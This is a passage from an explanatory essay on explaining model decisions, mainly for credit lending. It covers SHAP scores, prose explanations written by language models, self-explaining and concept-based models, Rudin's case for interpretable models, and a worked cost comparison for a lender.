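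A lender that uses counterfactuals also has to choose which ones to show. The table contains four ways to reach the same risk, and there are many more. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that choosing among them requires assumptions about people's lives that a lender may have no basis for making. Showing several options leaves more of the choice to the applicant, but it also reveals more about the model and makes the letter longer.

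A lender can reasonably send the main reasons for the refusal, followed by one or two feasible changes with actual figures. For example, the letter might cite missed payments and income, and add that the lender would approve a loan of £5,000 on the same details. Before sending it, the lender can run the altered application through the deployed model to check whether the change would have led to approval. This takes one model call, but a single call cannot check a ranking of reasons.

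## Clearer explanations or a simpler model

A clear refusal letter helps the applicant, but the bank still has to run the explainer behind it, check its output and choose its settings. The bank could present the scores more clearly, have a language model turn them into prose, use a model that produces its own explanations, or switch to a model that people can read. Some of these changes reduce the total work, while others only pass it to somebody else.

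### Fewer and more readable features

Readers often find the features harder to understand than the scores. Zytek and colleagues had to rework the feature list to suit child-welfare screeners, and somebody will have to rework it again when the model's features change.

Merging features before running the explainer, rather than afterwards, also saves computation. If a bank sorts its 50 features into eight groups, such as payment history and existing debt, there are 256 coalitions. With 100 background rows, an exact explanation takes 25,600 model calls, compared with 214,800 for the default sample with 50 separate features. The reader gets eight scores with no noise from sampling coalitions, but can't tell which feature within a group mattered.

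In text, the natural unit may be a word, a phrase or a sentence. *CafGa* (2025) presents an interactive tool that lets users choose the units, which suits someone who wants to study a few answers closely. But the user has to do the grouping, and each new choice of units needs a new set of scores. That is a lot of effort for routine work, and the interactive programs that Kaur and colleagues tested in 2024 tired their users without improving their answers.

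Better presentation also can't supply information that the scores lack. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a borrower with a good credit history whom a model labels high-risk, and the explanation given is the high credit score. A developer can see that the model has learned something backwards, but the explanation doesn't show how to correct it. Garouani and colleagues would like explainers to suggest changes to the model and let the developer try them, which would require a much larger program.

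### Scores rewritten as prose

Several teams have used language models to turn SHAP scores into ordinary sentences. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a program first puts the scores in a table, along with each feature's value, average and description. A language model receives the table and the prediction, with instructions to explain the four largest scores in at most ten sentences. A second call to a language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the draft. A simple program compares these with the table, and the model that wrote the draft revises it if anything differs.

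The check is necessary. He and Martens generated explanations for 100 cases from five datasets, including credit and diabetes data, and started from the worst of four sets of drafts. In that set, 31 of the 100 drafts misstated something, and about 17 of the 400 feature descriptions had the wrong sign. Someone reading one of those descriptions would think a feature had counted against an applicant when it had counted in their favour. After two rounds of revision by Claude Sonnet 4.5, three drafts still had errors. When the researchers added another agent to make the text flow better, 28 drafts had errors.

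Some of the errors arose because the language model followed common sense instead of the scores. For one student, a lack of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing an exam, but the language model wrote that it had lowered the chance. This kind of mistake is bad in an explanation because it hides a surprising score, which may be the only sign that the opaque model has learned something odd.

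The check also covers only ranks, signs and values, so a draft can pass even if it gives reasons that aren't in the SHAP scores. One draft that passed described a football team's fouls as "likely reflecting poor discipline that may have disrupted their flow".

Readers seem to like explanations written as prose. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents to plan, write and review an explanation for a particular audience. The reviewing agent caught a draft that told a patient that hypertension was a reason for a predicted stroke, although hypertension had a negative score. Language-model judges and surveyed readers preferred the system's explanations for patients and clinicians to those of all 11 alternatives. For data scientists, a single well-designed prompt did better. In *NEURON* (2026), clinical prose scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect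 human judgement, compared with 0.558 for raw SHAP scores. The features mentioned in the prose made up 94% of the total SHAP score.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prose explanations help readers make decisions, using language models in place of human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use, then acted as the readers. Across five tasks, such as guessing how large the forecast's error was, the prose never significantly improved their accuracy. Prose about the wrong week raised their confidence about as much as prose about the right one.

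In the most worrying test, the researchers fed false consumption figures to the forecasting model. The judges recognised its forecasts as unreliable 30% of the time without prose and only 15% with it. The prose was written to describe the scores faithfully, but the scores came from false inputs, so a check like He and Martens's could not have caught the problem. The judges were old language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment is more a reason to test prose on real readers than evidence of how they would behave.

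Explaining the scores in prose saves the reader some effort, but the language model that writes the prose can misstate the scores, and the checker can misread the prose. Writing one draft and two revisions, with a check after each, takes six calls to a language model. A lender that needs four short reasons can avoid these steps by filling in fixed sentences, such as "Missed payments raised your predicted risk". Tested templates also remove the risk that a language model will reverse a score's sign because the result seems implausible.

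### Models that score their own features

Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, remove the separate explainer. Their neural network, ViaSHAP, outputs one score per feature, and the program adds up the scores to get the prediction. Training minimises

prediction error + β × [f(x_S) − f(0) − sum of the scores in S]²

Here f(x_S) is the model's output when the features in a random coalition S keep their real values and the others take baseline values, and f(0) is the output when every feature is at its baseline. The number β sets the weight of the second part, which resembles FastSHAP's training error except that the model is trained together with its scores instead of being finished beforehand. The second part can reach zero only if the features don't interact, so training also pushes the model towards simpler behaviour. This may be one reason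 the scores became more accurate as β rose.

The best version used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, as an ordinary network does. Alkhatib and colleagues compared it with other models on 25 datasets using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect model). It had the best average rank, though its lead over XGBoost and random forests was not statistically significant. Versions built on ordinary neural networks did worse. It scored higher than XGBoost on a home-equity credit dataset (0.788 vs. 0.767) but lower on electricity data (0.930 vs. 0.973). All the models used default settings, and tuning might have changed the order.

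The scores always add up to the prediction, but they only approximate Shapley scores. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when both sets of scores have the same proportions, was 0.97 on some datasets, 0.84 on the home-equity data and 0.47 on one of the worst. The approximation was still significantly closer than FastSHAP's for the same models.

ViaSHAP produces explanations with almost no extra computation, but it takes longer to train, with 32 sampled coalitions per case. A bank could drop the explanation queue and the extra model calls. Its loan officers, however, would still see the same kind of score, which depends on a baseline and is just as easy to misread as the effect of changing an input. The network that produces the scores is also opaque, so nobody can inspect it to see why income received +0.06.

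### Concepts inside a language model

The most ambitious attempt so far at an inherently interpretable language model is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model built by the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Before training the model, they compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to label text with them. They then inserted a layer of these concepts between the body of the network and its output. The score for each possible output token is an exact sum of contributions from that layer and a remainder, so a user can see which concepts raised a token's score and can strengthen or weaken a concept.

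Steerling-8B also handles missing features better. It was trained to fill in masked tokens, so text with some words masked is the kind of input it was trained on.

The concept layer accounts for 4% of the parameters. In training runs across a thousandfold range of computation, it made the models worse by a small amount that did not grow with scale. The finished model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that had used two to 16 times as much computation. The training runs are better evidence of how much interpretability reduces performance, because the benchmark comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the difference in computation.

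Part of each prediction passes through unnamed concepts and the remainder, so the labels don't cover all of it. An organisation also has to adopt this model, because it can't add the layer to a finished model it rents. Reading the explanations may be no easier than before, since somebody still has to choose a few concepts from thousands and decide whether their names fit.

Developers can also read the internal activity of ordinary language models. Anthropic said in December 2026 that its tools for doing this inform its monitors but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

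### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on opaque models. Rudin reasoned in 2019 that if an explanation matched a model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the reader can't tell where. If a surrogate agrees with a credit model for 95% of applicants, one applicant in 20 gets an explanation of a decision that the model did not make. In an additive model, by contrast, the contribution shown for income is the number the model used.

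This objection applies most directly to surrogates. Exact SHAP scores don't have that kind of error, but they reduce a model's behaviour to one number per feature, and very different models can produce the same numbers.

Rudin and colleagues also deny that readable models have to be less accurate. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data, and researchers have built image networks that gain interpretability without losing accuracy. Benchmarks may understate the case for readable models because they use fixed datasets. In real projects, a team that can see what its model has learned can correct errors in the data and train again. The paper concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models wherever possible. A bank that did so would also no longer need an explainer, with its sampling noise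 and upkeep.

The argument for using a simpler model may hold for many tabular datasets but not for text and images, where the 2016 case for model-agnostic methods is strongest. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets.

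A model can also be simple in form and still too large to read, like the child-welfare model with its 461 features. An additive model with 50 features has 50 curves to inspect, and 1,225 more charts if it includes every pair of features. When Kaur and colleagues compared an additive model with SHAP, people using the additive model did better but still made many mistakes.

### How much accuracy a readable model loses

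The additive model in that comparison was the explainable boosting machine, which uses boosting to fit a curve to each feature and can add terms for selected pairs of features. On some problems, it performs almost as well as more complex models. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), its AUC was 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree package, and 0.8440 for TabICL.

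TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a network trained on huge numbers of artificial tables. It takes a new dataset as part of its input and needs no further training. TabICL took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while the explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds. At TabICL's speed, the 214,800 model calls for one default SHAP explanation would take about 47 minutes.

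The result also holds on average across many datasets. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.9188 for the explainable boosting machine on 40 datasets and 0.9174 for LightGBM, another boosted-tree package. Sixteen of the datasets were artificial and favoured the explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model. On the other 24, the reported averages imply AUCs of about 0.908 and 0.909 respectively. More compact models, which should be easier to read than the explainable boosting machine, trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points.

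This is compatible with the results of *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which show how often one model beats another but not by how much. The study rated models on 51 datasets with Elo, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. After tuning, LightGBM scored 1532, the explainable boosting machine 1292 and linear models 919. The 240-point gap between the first two means that LightGBM should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 80% of datasets. But a model that always lost by a thousandth would also get a very low rating, and a lender needs to know how much worse the readable model is on the lender's own data.

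The simplest models can perform much worse than complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models by macro F1, which averages the F1 score over all classes. Logistic regression scored 0.701 on one dataset, against 0.716 for XGBoost. On another, it scored 0.476 against 0.942. A decision tree reached 0.844 on the second dataset, so a team that tried only logistic regression would greatly overestimate how much performance it had to give up for a readable model.

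Opaque models have also improved since 2025. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that two tabular foundation models, Kumo-Tabular and TabPFN-3.5, scored 1957 and 1859 on TabArena's leaderboard in November 2026. Tuned CatBoost scored only 1382 in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Rudin's claim that algorithms perform similarly on tables is therefore weaker than it was in 2021, at least when judged by how often each model wins. If the two foundation models are as slow as TabICL, they will also be among the models that need the most computation to explain from outside. Some researchers want to make tabular foundation models readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a 2024 model that produces an additive model's curves in a single pass.

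Choosing a readable model takes work too. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best. A team therefore has to try several. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train, but that extra time is needed only when the team trains the model, not each time somebody asks for an explanation.

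### A choice for one lender

Suppose a lender makes 20,000 loans a year and refuses 5,000 applicants. Each refused applicant gets a letter with up to four reasons, and 500 of these applicants dispute the decision. A loan officer then reviews the case and can correct wrong data or offer a smaller loan. The lender rents a boosted-tree model with 50 features and uses KernelSHAP to explain its predictions. The vendor also offers an additive model with 15 readable features for the same fee, and would give the lender the model's curves.

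In this invented example, computation hardly matters compared with staff costs and bad loans. The 5,000 explanations take about 1.07 billion model calls, or 30 hours of requests if each request covers one coalition and takes ten milliseconds. Maintaining the explainer and retesting it after every model update costs £60,000 a year. Officers cost £40 an hour and spend half an hour on each dispute, or a quarter of an hour if they can read the model directly. When the lender tests both models on past applications, approving the same number of people with each, the additive model approves eight more borrowers who default, each costing the lender £5,000.

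| Yearly cost | Boosted trees with KernelSHAP | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Looking after the explainer | £60,000 | £0 |
| Officers' time on disputes | £10,000 | £5,000 |
| Extra defaults | £0 | £40,000 |
| Total | £70,000 | £45,000 |

This lender should switch. The additive model would still be cheaper even if it saved the officers no time, and it would break even at 13 extra defaults. But a difference of eight defaults could easily be due to chance, so the lender should repeat the test on several years of data.

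If the lender switched to a simpler model, it would still have to choose a comparison group to rank the reasons in a letter. Applicants who ask whether a smaller loan would be approved can get the answer from one call to either model. Neither the letters nor the disputes require a language model.

A lender ten times as large, with the same difference in accuracy, should instead keep the boosted trees. With the simpler model, its 80 extra defaults would cost £400,000 a year and its officers' time £50,000. Keeping the boosted trees would cost only £160,000, because one explainer can serve ten times as many applicants for about the same upkeep.
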